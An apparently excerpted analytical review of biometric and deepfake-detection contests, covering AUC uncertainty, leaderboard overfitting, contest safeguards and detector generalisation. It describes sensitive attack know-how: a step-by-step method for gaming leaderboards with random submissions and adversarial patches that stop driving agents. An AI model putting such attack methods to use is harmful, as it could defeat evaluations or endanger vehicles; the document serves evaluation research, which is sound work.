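*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a US government test of nine commercial liveness checks on photos of 634 volunteers, taken with three models of smartphone. The vendors had set their software to reject about 1% of real people. The researchers counted a product as successful if it rejected fewer than 3% of them on every phone.

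In office lighting, seven of the nine products met this limit. Four met it when volunteers used an app that took the picture automatically, without help from staff. Only one met it in low light, and it was also the only one that stayed under 3% in all three settings. Another product rejected almost nobody in office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

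Howard and colleagues measured only how these products treated real people, so their results do not show which ones stopped the most attacks. A product can do well on one measure by doing badly on the other. The liveness results of the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally, published in 2026, also showed large differences between products. Liveness checks did better than checks of identity documents but far worse than face matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The matching phase compared selfies with ID documents, so strong results there do not mean a recogniser would withstand an adversarial example.

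Open contests on liveness also continue. Incode (2026), an identity verification company, announced that it had won the video category of LivDet-Face 2026. The organisers tested entries on data that the teams had not seen.

### Morphs and injected video

A morph, like Ben's altered photo in the example above, is a photo that blends two people's faces so that either person can match it. If Anna gets a morph onto her passport, Ben may be able to travel with it. A liveness check at the border would not help, because Ben is a live person in front of the camera.

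NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing test of morph detection software with results updated in January 2026, compares how many morphs each program misses when it wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine photos. Fixing the false alarm rate prevents a program from scoring well by flagging almost everything. The 0.3% limit is also strict. MTFace, the winner of the 2024 liveness contest, rejected 3.75% of real faces, more than 12 times that rate.

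Injected video bypasses the camera. The attacker may play a deepfake through a virtual camera, a program that a phone or computer treats as a real camera. The digital fakes in the 2024 and 2025 contests resemble what such an attacker might send, but those contests tested only whether software could recognise the fakes. A company can also try to detect the virtual camera.

Recent evidence on injection comes largely from laboratories that test one company's product at a time. FaceTec announced that its product accepted none of 48 injection attacks in a test by the laboratory BixeLab, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*. ID Tech Wire's *Data Cards* reports that another company, Aware, announced a similar result in May 2026. Companies have little reason to announce a failed test, so these results are weak evidence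 about the industry as a whole. Even for a single product, 48 failed attacks leave some doubt, because an attack that worked 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing in all 48 tries if they were independent.

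## How far can the rankings be trusted?

A large score gap between contest entries usually reflects a real difference between them, but a small gap often does not. Two equally good detectors can rank in either order by chance, because the test images may happen to suit one of them. Teams can also fit their entries to the leaderboard by submitting many versions and keeping whichever scores best. Organisers have several safeguards against this kind of fitting, but most of these do not reduce the effect of chance.

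### How much an AUC varies by chance

The standard error of a score is roughly how much it would typically vary if the organisers drew new test sets of the same kind. For AUC, a common estimate is a 1982 formula by Hanley and McNeil, given in *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a paper on gene data:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_f-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_f \, n_r}}$$

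Here $A$ is the AUC, $n_f$ the number of fakes and $n_r$ the number of real images. $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ estimates the chance that two random fakes both score above the same real image. $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ estimates the chance that one fake scores above two random real images.

For an AUC of 0.92 on 500 real and 500 fake images, $Q_1$ is 0.8519, $Q_2$ is 0.8817 and $A^2$ is 0.8464. The numerator is 0.0736 + 499 × 0.00545 + 499 × 0.03527, or about 20.4. Dividing by 250,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.009. A detector that scores 0.92 could therefore easily have a true AUC from 0.90 to 0.94.

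The public test set of the NTIRE 2026 deepfake contest was this size, and AntInternational led ShallowReal on it by 0.9234 to 0.9218. The lead of 0.0016 is less than a fifth of the standard error, so it is very weak evidence that AntInternational's detector was better.

The formula is approximate because it uses only the AUC, not the individual scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with a more detailed method on 40 datasets from drug research and reports close agreement. A bigger concern is that the formula treats every image as independent, so it understates the uncertainty when many test images show the same few people.

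### Why the same images call for a paired test

When two teams are scored on the same test images, a set that happens to be unusually hard will lower both scores without changing the gap much. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the two detectors' results on each image.

Suppose two detectors label the same 1,000 images. Both are right on 900, both are wrong on 60, only the first is right on 25, and only the second is right on 15. The first therefore leads by 10 images. If each had labelled a different set of 1,000 images, the standard error of that lead would be about 12 images. Because they labelled the same images, only the 40 on which they disagree affect the lead, and the paired standard error is about 6. The evidence that the first detector is better is about twice as strong as it would be with separate sets, though still weak.

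For two AUCs, the standard error of the gap is:

$$SE_{gap} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r \, SE_1 SE_2}$$

The correlation $r$ measures how closely the two AUCs would rise and fall together from one test set to another. With a standard error of 0.009 for each AUC, the gap between them has a standard error of 0.013 if $r$ is 0 and 0.006 if $r$ is 0.8. AntInternational's lead of 0.0016 is much smaller than either standard error. It would pass the usual 5% significance test only if $r$ were above 0.995. If $r$ were 0.8, a contest would need about 50,000 real and 50,000 fake images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap that small.

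Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated similar figures for medicine in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. A study would need between 909 and 3,709 people in each group to tell an AUC of 0.82 from one of 0.80, depending on the type of data and how strongly the two tests' results are correlated.

Organisers can estimate the uncertainty of the gap between two teams' AUCs with a bootstrap, using the software package *pROC*. The program draws a new test set at random from the old one, so that some images appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates both AUCs. By default it repeats this 2,000 times and measures how much the gap varies. The bootstrap needs both teams' scores for every image, so readers cannot repeat it from a table of AUCs.

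The same arithmetic supports ShallowReal's win in the NTIRE contest. On the private test set, its lead of 0.034 over INTSIG was about 2.4 standard errors, even without allowing for pairing. INTSIG's lead of 0.013 over AntInternational was less than one standard error, so the order of second and third place is much less certain.

### Close finishes

The five prize winners in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge had log losses of 0.4279, 0.4284, 0.4345, 0.4347 and 0.4371, where lower is better. In *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023), Yuhang Lu and Touradj Ebrahimi argued that removing a few fakes or blurring the videos slightly more could easily have changed the order, and they called this way of ranking unreliable.

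The uncertainty in the rankings was not calculated, but a single video could account for the gap between first and second place. In a test of 10,000 videos, a detector that gives one fake a 0.01 probability of being fake, instead of 0.99, raises its average log loss by about 0.0005, which is the size of that gap.

The detection track of DFGC 2022 had an even closer finish behind the winner, HanChen, who was well ahead with a private AUC of 0.9085. The teams in second, third and fourth place scored 0.8672, 0.8670 and 0.8665, each with a standard error of about 0.006. The organisers gave prizes to the top three, so a gap of 0.0005 decided the last prize. The standard errors are probably too small, because the private set's 2,166 studio clips showed only 20 people.

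Larger test sets don't always separate the top entries either. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed a contest on predicting photo quality, run by the competition website Kaggle. They compared the leader on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine entries, using paired tests on 8,400 private items. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

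### How repeated submissions inflate a score

Suppose a team builds several detectors that all have a true AUC of 0.92 and tests each on the same 500 real and 500 fake images. Some will score above 0.92 by luck, and the team will keep the one that scores highest. The table shows the best score the team should expect.

| Equal detectors tried | Expected best AUC if their luck is unrelated | Expected best AUC if the correlation is 0.8 |
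|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 10 | 0.934 | 0.926 |
| 100 | 0.943 | 0.930 |

Versions of one detector usually make similar mistakes, so the last column is more realistic. Even in that column, picking the best of 100 versions raises the test score by 0.01, although the detector is no better. On new images of the same kind, the chosen detector should score 0.92 again. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that choosing a model by its test score can make its true error look much smaller than it is.

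The problem can get worse when teams use each score to design the next entry. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes this from preparing all the models first and testing them in one go. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task:

1. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers. Each gets about half of them right.
2. The attacker keeps the lists that scored at least 50%. Luck has made these slightly better than chance on the items behind the leaderboard.
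3. For each item, the attacker submits the answer that most of these lists gave.

If the leaderboard is scored on 4,000 items, a typical list in the second step gets only about 50.6% of them right. The majority vote combines many of these small advantages, so after 400 random submissions it should get about 57%. It still gets 50% on any other items, because the attacker has learned nothing about the task.

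### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds small improvements:

1. The organisers' program calculates the error of a new submission.
2. If the error is lower than the team's last published result by more than a set margin, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it.
3. Otherwise the program shows the old result again.

Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a team's published error is 0.10. A submission with an error of 0.094 leaves the published error at 0.10, so the team cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. The next submission has an error of 0.087, which the program publishes as 0.09. To see another change, the team must get its error below 0.08.

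A team can therefore climb only a limited number of steps, however often it submits. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. With the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on the error grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, halving this limit takes about eight times as much test data, while halving an ordinary standard error takes four times as much.

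The right margin is hard to guess, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own. It compares a new submission with the team's previous best on every item, as in a paired test, and publishes the result only if the improvement exceeds one standard error. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions to the photo contest. Only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed, so the method did not spoil an ordinary contest with little overfitting.

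The Ladder is weaker against a team with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also assumes that the score is an average of the errors on separate items. Most deepfake contests use AUC, which compares pairs of items, so their organisers would have to adapt the Ladder.

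### How much overfitting happens in practice?

The best evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), which covers 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle gives entrants all the test items without the answers. It scores some items on the public leaderboard and keeps the scores on the rest private until the competition ends. Because Kaggle normally splits the items at random, an entry that has not overfitted should score about the same on both parts.

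Most entries had similar public and private scores. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was usually within two percentage points and about as likely to favour the public score as the private one. One competition had 35,247 submissions and still showed little sign of overfitting. The differences were somewhat larger among the top 10% of entries. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public leaderboard overstated the accuracy of these entries by about one percentage point.

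Five competitions had larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues attribute these to flaws in the test data. One had not split its data properly at random. Three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 items, and another had about 4,000 items from only seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a related study of how engineers choose a model's settings, also found that the problem is often absent. About 60% of the tuning runs it examined showed no sign that choosing settings by validation score had led to a worse choice.

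These results are more reassuring about scores than about ranks. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the Kaggle study as evidence that public leaderboards predicted the private order remarkably well. But Roelofs and colleagues, who ran that study, deliberately did not analyse changes in rank. They note that when many teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted.

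Unlike Kaggle's contests, security contests often have test sets much smaller than 10,000 items, and organisers often make the private set harder on purpose. A lower score on the private set may then be due to harder data rather than overfitting.

### How well do the safeguards work?

The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
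| Submission limits | Trying many versions and keeping the luckiest | Slow tuning over a long contest |
| Short test window | Retraining on the test files | Labelling the files by eye |
| Private data | Fitting an entry to the leaderboard | Chance, and disputes over which data should count |
| Code submission | Writing the answers by hand | Forbidden training data |
| Retraining under supervision | Hiding how a model was made | Small differences between training runs |
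| Required reports | Winning with an unexplained method | Mistakes in a team's own account |

Teams can make many submissions even under a daily limit. The CVPR 2026 driving contest allowed two a day, or about 50 per team in its first phase. NTIRE allowed only one submission on its public test set and gave teams 24 hours. But a person who spends ten seconds on each image can label 1,000 by hand in under three hours, and Hopf and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out for the public set. Teams could not have labelled the private set by hand because they never received it.

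#### SAFE: contestants never saw the data

The 2025 SAFE challenge on AI-generated video released no test data. Teams uploaded their detectors, and the organisers' system ran them without internet access, so the detectors could not send the videos back to the teams. Twelve teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days, with a limit of three a day.

The teams could still learn from the scores, because the public leaderboard showed separate results for 10 of the 21 sources of real video and 6 of the 13 video generators, without naming them. The final ranking used all the sources, including those on the public leaderboard, so it was not a completely fresh test.

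Trapeznikov and colleagues report that the top five teams' average AUC was 0.94 on the public generators and 0.84 on the withheld ones. Overfitting could explain some of the drop, but the withheld generators also included unusual types, such as one that animates a person from a sound recording. On real videos, the average was 0.89 for both public and withheld sources. The teams' training data may matter more. ISPL-Realynx trained on more than 45 generators and fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, while DASH trained on only one generator and fell from 0.95 to 0.81.

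SAFE's organisers protected the data better than they documented the teams' methods. They did not inspect the teams' code or require a full description of their methods, so their account of why the best detectors worked is incomplete.

#### DeepID: most of the score from private data

The DeepID Challenge of 2025 tested software for detecting forged identity documents. The organisers made the forgeries by swapping the face or altering the text. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues report in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* that the contest drew more than 100 registrations and that 26 teams submitted working detectors. The organisers ran the detectors on a server with no network connection.

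The contest measured detection by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of its targets and raises few false alarms. Made-up identity cards, similar to those in the training data, supplied 30% of the final score. The other 70% came from 20,000 images of real documents that the teams never received.

| Team | Made-up cards | Private documents | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
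| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 | 0.712 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 | 0.709 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Sunlight won, but two teams, Incode and UAM-Biometrics, did better on the private documents. Incode would have won if those documents had counted for 80% of the score, and UAM-Biometrics would have won if they had counted for 85%. The final order therefore depended on how the organisers weighted each kind of document, as well as on how good the detectors were.

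Six teams beat the baseline, two of them narrowly. Hardik's detector was slightly worse than the baseline on the private documents, and Reagvis's was better by only 0.001. Both teams chose the weights in their scoring formulas by testing them on made-up cards, which may be why they gained mostly on those cards.

#### DFGC 2022: checking code and retraining models

In DFGC 2022, the top three teams on the public leaderboard finished in the last three places of the final ranking. The test data were probably the main reason, though overfitting may have contributed. One of these teams, walk_at_zoo, had the highest AUC (0.931) on private clips made in the same way as the public ones. But on clips from face-swapping apps and YouTube it scored only 0.451, worse than guessing, and it came last overall.

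The final ranking also left out teams that did not send their code. The organisers asked the top 13 teams for it, but only eight responded.

The organisers then inspected the top three teams' training code and data, partly by video call, and had each team retrain its models three times. On the public test set, each team's best retrained AUC was within 0.02 of its leaderboard score, a difference the organisers accepted. They expected the new models to do slightly worse, because training involves chance and the leaderboard had kept only each team's best result.

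This is good evidence that the teams described their training honestly. It does not confirm the exact order, since a tolerance of 0.02 is 40 times the gap between third and fourth place. Retraining all the leading teams' models several times and averaging their private scores would better show which method was best.

#### Required reports

Requiring a report lets other researchers examine a winning method and try to reproduce it. But enforcing the requirement can make the ranking a worse guide to the strength of the entries. The organisers of the CVPR driving contest enforced it by removing two of the seven best entries, even though those attacks had earned their scores.

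### Noise from AI judges and human raters

The CVPR driving contest had another source of uncertainty because a language model judged the answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that the same submission could score slightly differently if evaluated again, but they do not say by how much. The top two teams, MR-CAS and team_tong, were only 0.70 points apart.

If repeated scores for one entry had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap between two entries would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from this noise alone. If the leaderboard kept each team's best score, a team that submitted the same files 40 times would gain about one point on average. Organisers could reduce the noise by scoring the final entries several times and publishing the average, along with the spread. Averaging would not correct a judge that consistently favoured certain kinds of answer.

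Human raters add noise too. In the face-swap track of DFGC 2022, the five raters watched the different teams' versions of each clip one after another, which made them easier to compare, much as a paired test does. But with only five raters, one person's taste can matter a great deal. If one rater scored a team's videos one point higher in a single category, such as realism, the team's total would rise by 0.2 points. In the final round, only 0.21 points separated felixrosberg, in third place with 22.34, from the next team, Lio, with 22.13.

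## Do contest results hold outside the contest?

Deepfake detectors that do well in a contest usually do worse on deepfakes from other sources, and some do no better than guessing. This doesn't make the contests unfair, because a ranking is fair if it puts the entries that do best on the organisers' own test data first. But a fair ranking doesn't show whether those entries keep their high scores on other data, or whether they still beat their rivals there.

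### When two contests exchanged data

After DFGC 2021, Peng and colleagues tested the two best detectors from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge on several collections. The table gives their AUCs.

| Test data | Facebook winner | Facebook runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's own face swaps | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Celeb-DF, a public collection of face swaps | 0.904 | 0.950 |
| Internet videos collected by Facebook | 0.717 | 0.724 |
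| Final face swaps from DFGC 2021 | 0.682 | 0.696 |

The runner-up had a higher AUC than the winner on all four collections. Facebook ranked teams by log loss, so a different measure could have produced a different winner even on the same videos.

Many of the DFGC images contained adversarial noise, so the last row tests resistance to attack as well as detection of unfamiliar fakes. The internet videos are probably a better guide to everyday use, and the winner's AUC on them was also far below 0.984.

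The best AUC in DFGC was 0.94, but none of its detectors scored above 0.682 on Facebook's face swaps or above 0.732 on FaceForensics++. The rules let teams train only on material from Celeb-DF, which probably explains part of the drop.

A team's DFGC score also barely predicted its score on other datasets. The correlation between the detectors' AUCs on DFGC data and on Facebook's data was 0.065, and for FaceForensics++ it was 0.189, on a scale where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. If the test covered all 28 detectors on the final leaderboard, the true correlation with Facebook's data could plausibly be as high as about 0.4, but a strong correlation would be implausible.

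Facebook's organisers, Dolhansky and colleagues, were more optimistic and concluded that training on the contest's data helps with real deepfakes. They report that the best models reached an AUC of 0.734 on the internet videos, well above guessing, and that submissions which did well on the organisers' videos tended to do well on the internet ones too. But many submissions were close to random, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between detectors that worked and detectors that didn't. Among the five prize winners, the order on internet videos was almost the reverse of the order on the organisers' videos, partly because of how they were selected. The five had nearly equal overall scores, so a team behind on one half of the test had to be ahead on the other.

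### How the order changed in DFGC 2022

DFGC 2022 tested the detectors on both its own studio clips and 895 clips from face-swapping apps and YouTube, mostly scenes from films and television. The table lists the AUCs reported by Peng and colleagues, ordered by public score.

| Team | Public studio clips | Private studio clips | Apps and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| xwj | 0.9618 | 0.9178 | 0.7207 |
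| walk_at_zoo | 0.9599 | 0.9314 | 0.4507 |
| leobryan | 0.9565 | 0.8644 | 0.8132 |
| HanChen | 0.9521 | 0.9178 | 0.8955 |
| guanjz | 0.9483 | 0.9110 | 0.7461 |
| OPDAI | 0.9297 | 0.8836 | 0.8511 |
| wany | 0.9078 | 0.8552 | 0.8408 |
| jiachenlei | 0.8666 | 0.8746 | 0.8740 |

The teams' ranking on the public set roughly matched their ranking on the private studio clips, with a rank correlation of 0.66. On the clips from apps and YouTube, the teams that led on the public set tended to do worst, with a rank correlation of −0.67. Both figures are imprecise because there were only eight teams. Someone choosing a detector by its public score would have passed over jiachenlei, which came last on the public set but second on the clips from apps and YouTube.

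The walk_at_zoo detector failed mainly on real footage. It missed only 8.3% of the fakes from apps and YouTube but labelled 83.0% of the real clips as fake, compared with 16.0% for HanChen's detector. The walk_at_zoo detector had probably learned to treat something common in films and television as a sign of forgery. A contest therefore needs varied real videos as much as varied fakes. Peng and colleagues had already named the lack of variety in the real images as a weakness of their 2021 contest.

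### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test, made up of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible deepfakes in 2024. Much of the material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service for checking suspicious files. The collection covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

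Seven people labelled the files by tracing them to their sources and looking for signs of AI, and they left out any files they could not classify. The team's leader rechecked about a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% to 9% of them, depending on the medium. Most disagreements were about whether a file belonged in the "unknown" group.

The researchers then tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium. The detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data their developers had used. The table gives the best AUC in each group on the new material.

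| Medium | Open-source, as released | Open-source, after further training | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their own video scores give a fall of about 41%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that drops by half from a perfect score of 1 can no longer tell real from fake.

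For the middle column, the researchers trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The large gains for video and audio suggest that unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than poor design. But the new training and test files came from the same collection and year, so the gains may not last when forgers change their tools.

The commercial results date from December 2024, when no product reached 90% accuracy. The products' audio score is probably too high, because some labels depended on commercial detectors. When sources could not settle whether a recording was fake, the labellers called it fake only if they heard signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. But the collection as a whole is harder to classify than ordinary uploads, because people often submitted files they could not judge themselves.

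A forger could easily exploit some of the failures. Background music lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%. Video detectors, as released, were 31% less accurate when a video contained both real and altered faces, a mixture that most benchmarks leave out.

### Fully generated video in 2026

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on clips from newer video generators. It matched 271 real clips of people speaking in public with 2,420 clips from seven generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. The generators worked from a description of a real clip, and in some cases from its first frame, so the real and fake clips show similar scenes.

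All nine detectors were published in 2025 or 2026, but they were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The best, GenD-PE, had an AUC of 0.697 on the new clips, compared with 0.899 on a recent collection of face swaps and animated faces. DFD-FCG fell from 0.943 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

The averages hide large differences between generators. A detector called PwTF-DVD scored 0.929 on clips that the open-source generator Wan 2.2 made from text, but 0.267 on clips from Veo 3.1, where it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real clip. A contest with fakes from only one generator could therefore make it look excellent or useless, depending on the generator.

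To test how much of the failure came from old training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo 3.1 and from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine, although it had seen no clips from either. On Kling 3.0 it fell from 0.710 to 0.699. Retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average AUC over all generators from 0.760 to 0.723. Newer training data can help a great deal, but the effect depends on which generator it comes from, and the researchers tried this with only one detector.

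People struggled too. In 232 sessions with silent five-second clips, participants recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos, a balanced accuracy of about 64%. They called only 24% of the real clips "fake", whereas someone guessing would call real and fake clips "fake" equally often. Shykula and colleagues therefore understate the participants' performance when they call the 52.6% barely above chance.

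### Can a continuous contest keep detectors current?

One way to deal with ageing training data is to run a contest continuously. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a contest in which some participants submit detectors and others supply new fakes, earning more when these fool the current detectors. Miyachi and Uys's company, BitMind, builds its product from the winning entries.

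BitMind's April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and 0.822 on the videos, slightly above the best commercial results in the table. Those results were 16 months older, though, so BitMind had much longer to gather training data.

Comparing BitMind's own versions is more informative. Newer versions did better on a fixed set of images and videos from generators absent from the oldest version's training data, with AUC rising from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. This is evidence that frequent updates help, though it comes from a company testing its own product. It doesn't show that a detector can handle generators nobody has collected from yet, since the newer versions may have been trained on some of the generators in the test set.

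BitMind's detector caught just 24% of the fake videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* when its threshold was strict enough to flag only 1% of the real ones, a weakness that its AUC did not show.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector's error rates stay the same outside the contest, most of its alarms can be false where fakes are rare, as the calculation with GRIP-UNINA's SAFE results showed.

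Suppose 1 in 1,000 uploads is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and flags 5% of real uploads. Out of 100,000 uploads, 100 are fake and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 real uploads, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged uploads are fake, or about 1.8%.

A website could still use the detector as a first filter. A flagged upload is about 18 times as likely to be fake as a random one, and human reviewers would have 5,085 items to check instead of 100,000. Automatic removal would be a mistake, because it would delete 55 real items for every fake. The detector would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of real items for half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 90% of the fakes. With a stricter threshold, a detector usually catches fewer fakes. If it caught 24% of fakes and flagged 1% of real items, as in BitMind's figures, about 2.3%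 of its alarms would be correct.

### Did researchers prepare for the wrong threats?

A detector could also work well on new face swaps and still miss the deepfakes that cause most of the harm. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on fake videos of public figures, while the damage has come mainly from sexual images made without consent and from cloned voices used in scams.

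Raza sorted 438 papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that dealt with a specific threat, 276 (71.0%) concerned face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures. Another 111 concerned audio, almost all of it recorded in advance. One paper focused on sexual images made by people the victim knows, one on fakes spread through private messages, and none on detection during a live call. None of the 13 widely cited benchmarks that Raza examined covered live conditions or sexual images of private individuals.

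Raza compares these counts with evidence of harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Deepfakes affected more than 500 schools in South Korea in 2024. That year, an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any major election in 2024.

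The category of "public-figure video" is broader than its name suggests. Raza's main example of inherited habits includes Facebook's contest data, but Dolhansky and colleagues filmed paid actors in everyday settings, partly to represent harm to people who are not public figures. A detector that finds traces of face swapping can work whether or not the person is famous. Raza also sorted the papers with keyword rules and did not check a sample by hand. The lack of work on live calls is therefore a firmer finding than the exact share of 71.0%.

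The strongest objection to Raza's argument, as Raza acknowledges, is that a disaster that has not happened yet may still happen. Video generators are improving quickly, and a convincing fake released just before a close vote could do damage that no later correction would undo. Raza accepts that work on political deepfakes should continue, but argues that a possible future harm cannot justify neglecting larger present ones. That seems right for deciding which project to fund next, but it is weaker as a criticism of past work, because nobody could have known in 2019 which threats would grow fastest.

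Another reply is that detectors may have prevented the disaster. Raza answers that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the known political fakes, and that no published record shows detection software stopping a fake that would otherwise have changed an election result.

The practical difficulty for contest organisers is data. They can film actors and swap their faces, but they cannot distribute abuse images, and telephone companies and police hold most recordings of scam calls. Raza suggests sending detectors to the organisations that hold such material and returning only the scores. SAFE and DeepID already did much the same, running teams' detectors on files the teams never received.

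### When the rest of the car overrules the model

In driving, an attack can fool a model without changing what the car does. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong and colleagues, November 2025) reports tests of adversarial patches on three driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. Each agent includes a camera-based model and software that turns the model's output into steering and braking. All three had been entered in CARLA's public driving competition, and the researchers attacked them without changing their code.

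The attacker had full access to the model but could not alter the GPS signal or the rest of the software. The researchers placed the patches in the simulated town and optimised them over images from several drives, with one of two aims:

- **Stopping:** A patch on a straight road made all three agents stop, so they failed to complete the route. Against TCP, the attack worked only after the researchers had corrected the patch for the simulator's lighting.
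- **Steering:** Patches were meant to push the car into the opposite lane on the straight road, or to make it miss a right turn. They changed the direction that the models in TCP and NEAT predicted, but the cars stayed on course.

TCP and NEAT each predict a series of points for the car to follow. If these points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule makes the agent steer towards the target instead. A controller then converts the planned path into steering and speed commands, which can also weaken a sudden change in the path. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT still made its turn without its rules, probably because of its controller.

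The rules had no similar effect on the stopping attack. GPS gives a car's route but not whether the road ahead is clear, so an agent has less basis for overriding a model's command to brake.

A contest that scored only the models in TCP and NEAT would have counted the steering patches as successes. Even with fair scoring, it could rank a harmless attack above one that stops the car. The CVPR 2026 contest has this limitation because it tested models without the rest of a car's software. Organisers could reduce the problem by running the leading attacks against complete agents and publishing both the model's error and the car's behaviour. Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard for attacks and defences on whole agents.

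Their results do not rule out stronger attacks. They tested only two places in one simulated town, and the attacker did not design the patches around the GPS rules. By their analysis, those rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations, but such attacks may be possible in the others. They turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, so a printed patch might work less well in changing daylight.

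## What does research gain from these contests?

A contest can produce methods and data that other researchers use, even if its ranking means little elsewhere. In 2026, teams were still using the momentum attack from NIPS 2017, and they still train detectors on videos from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. The contests' reports are less useful as explanations, because few show which part of a winning entry made it win.

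### Methods that stayed in use

A citation or a link to code is good evidence that a method passed from one contest to another. Similarities between entries and shared authors, as with AISC and the later paper on deepfake attribution, are weaker evidence.

TSAIL won at NIPS 2017 with the momentum attack, in which each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Four years later, the winning detection team in DFGC 2021 used the same attack to make training images. The report by Peng and colleagues cites TSAIL's paper for the method.

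TSAIL designed its momentum attack to transfer better between models, but in tests by one AADD-2025 team it helped mainly against detectors the team could inspect. The team's entry, *MIG-COW*, built on the momentum attack. The team compared several attacks on the contest's images, using the same limit on pixel changes and 25 steps for each. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the two released detectors 58% of the time, and the momentum attack fooled them 91% of the time. Against the two hidden detectors, momentum raised the success rate only from about 4% to 6%.

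In the CVPR 2026 driving contest, the teams in second, third and fourth place all used momentum, according to Zhang and colleagues. JNU_AdvML kept the whole running total of earlier gradients at each step, as TSAIL had. WZBC_AbeLiuXL kept 40% of it and team_tong 30%. At 30%, a gradient's influence falls below 3% of its initial level after three more steps. Neither WZBC_AbeLiuXL nor team_tong published a comparison of settings, so it is unclear whether reducing the influence of earlier gradients helped.

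The contest tested the attack against many defences that TSAIL had not built or chosen, which a paper's own experiments rarely do. The attack's continued use may not be due only to the contest, since later teams could have found it through TSAIL's paper.

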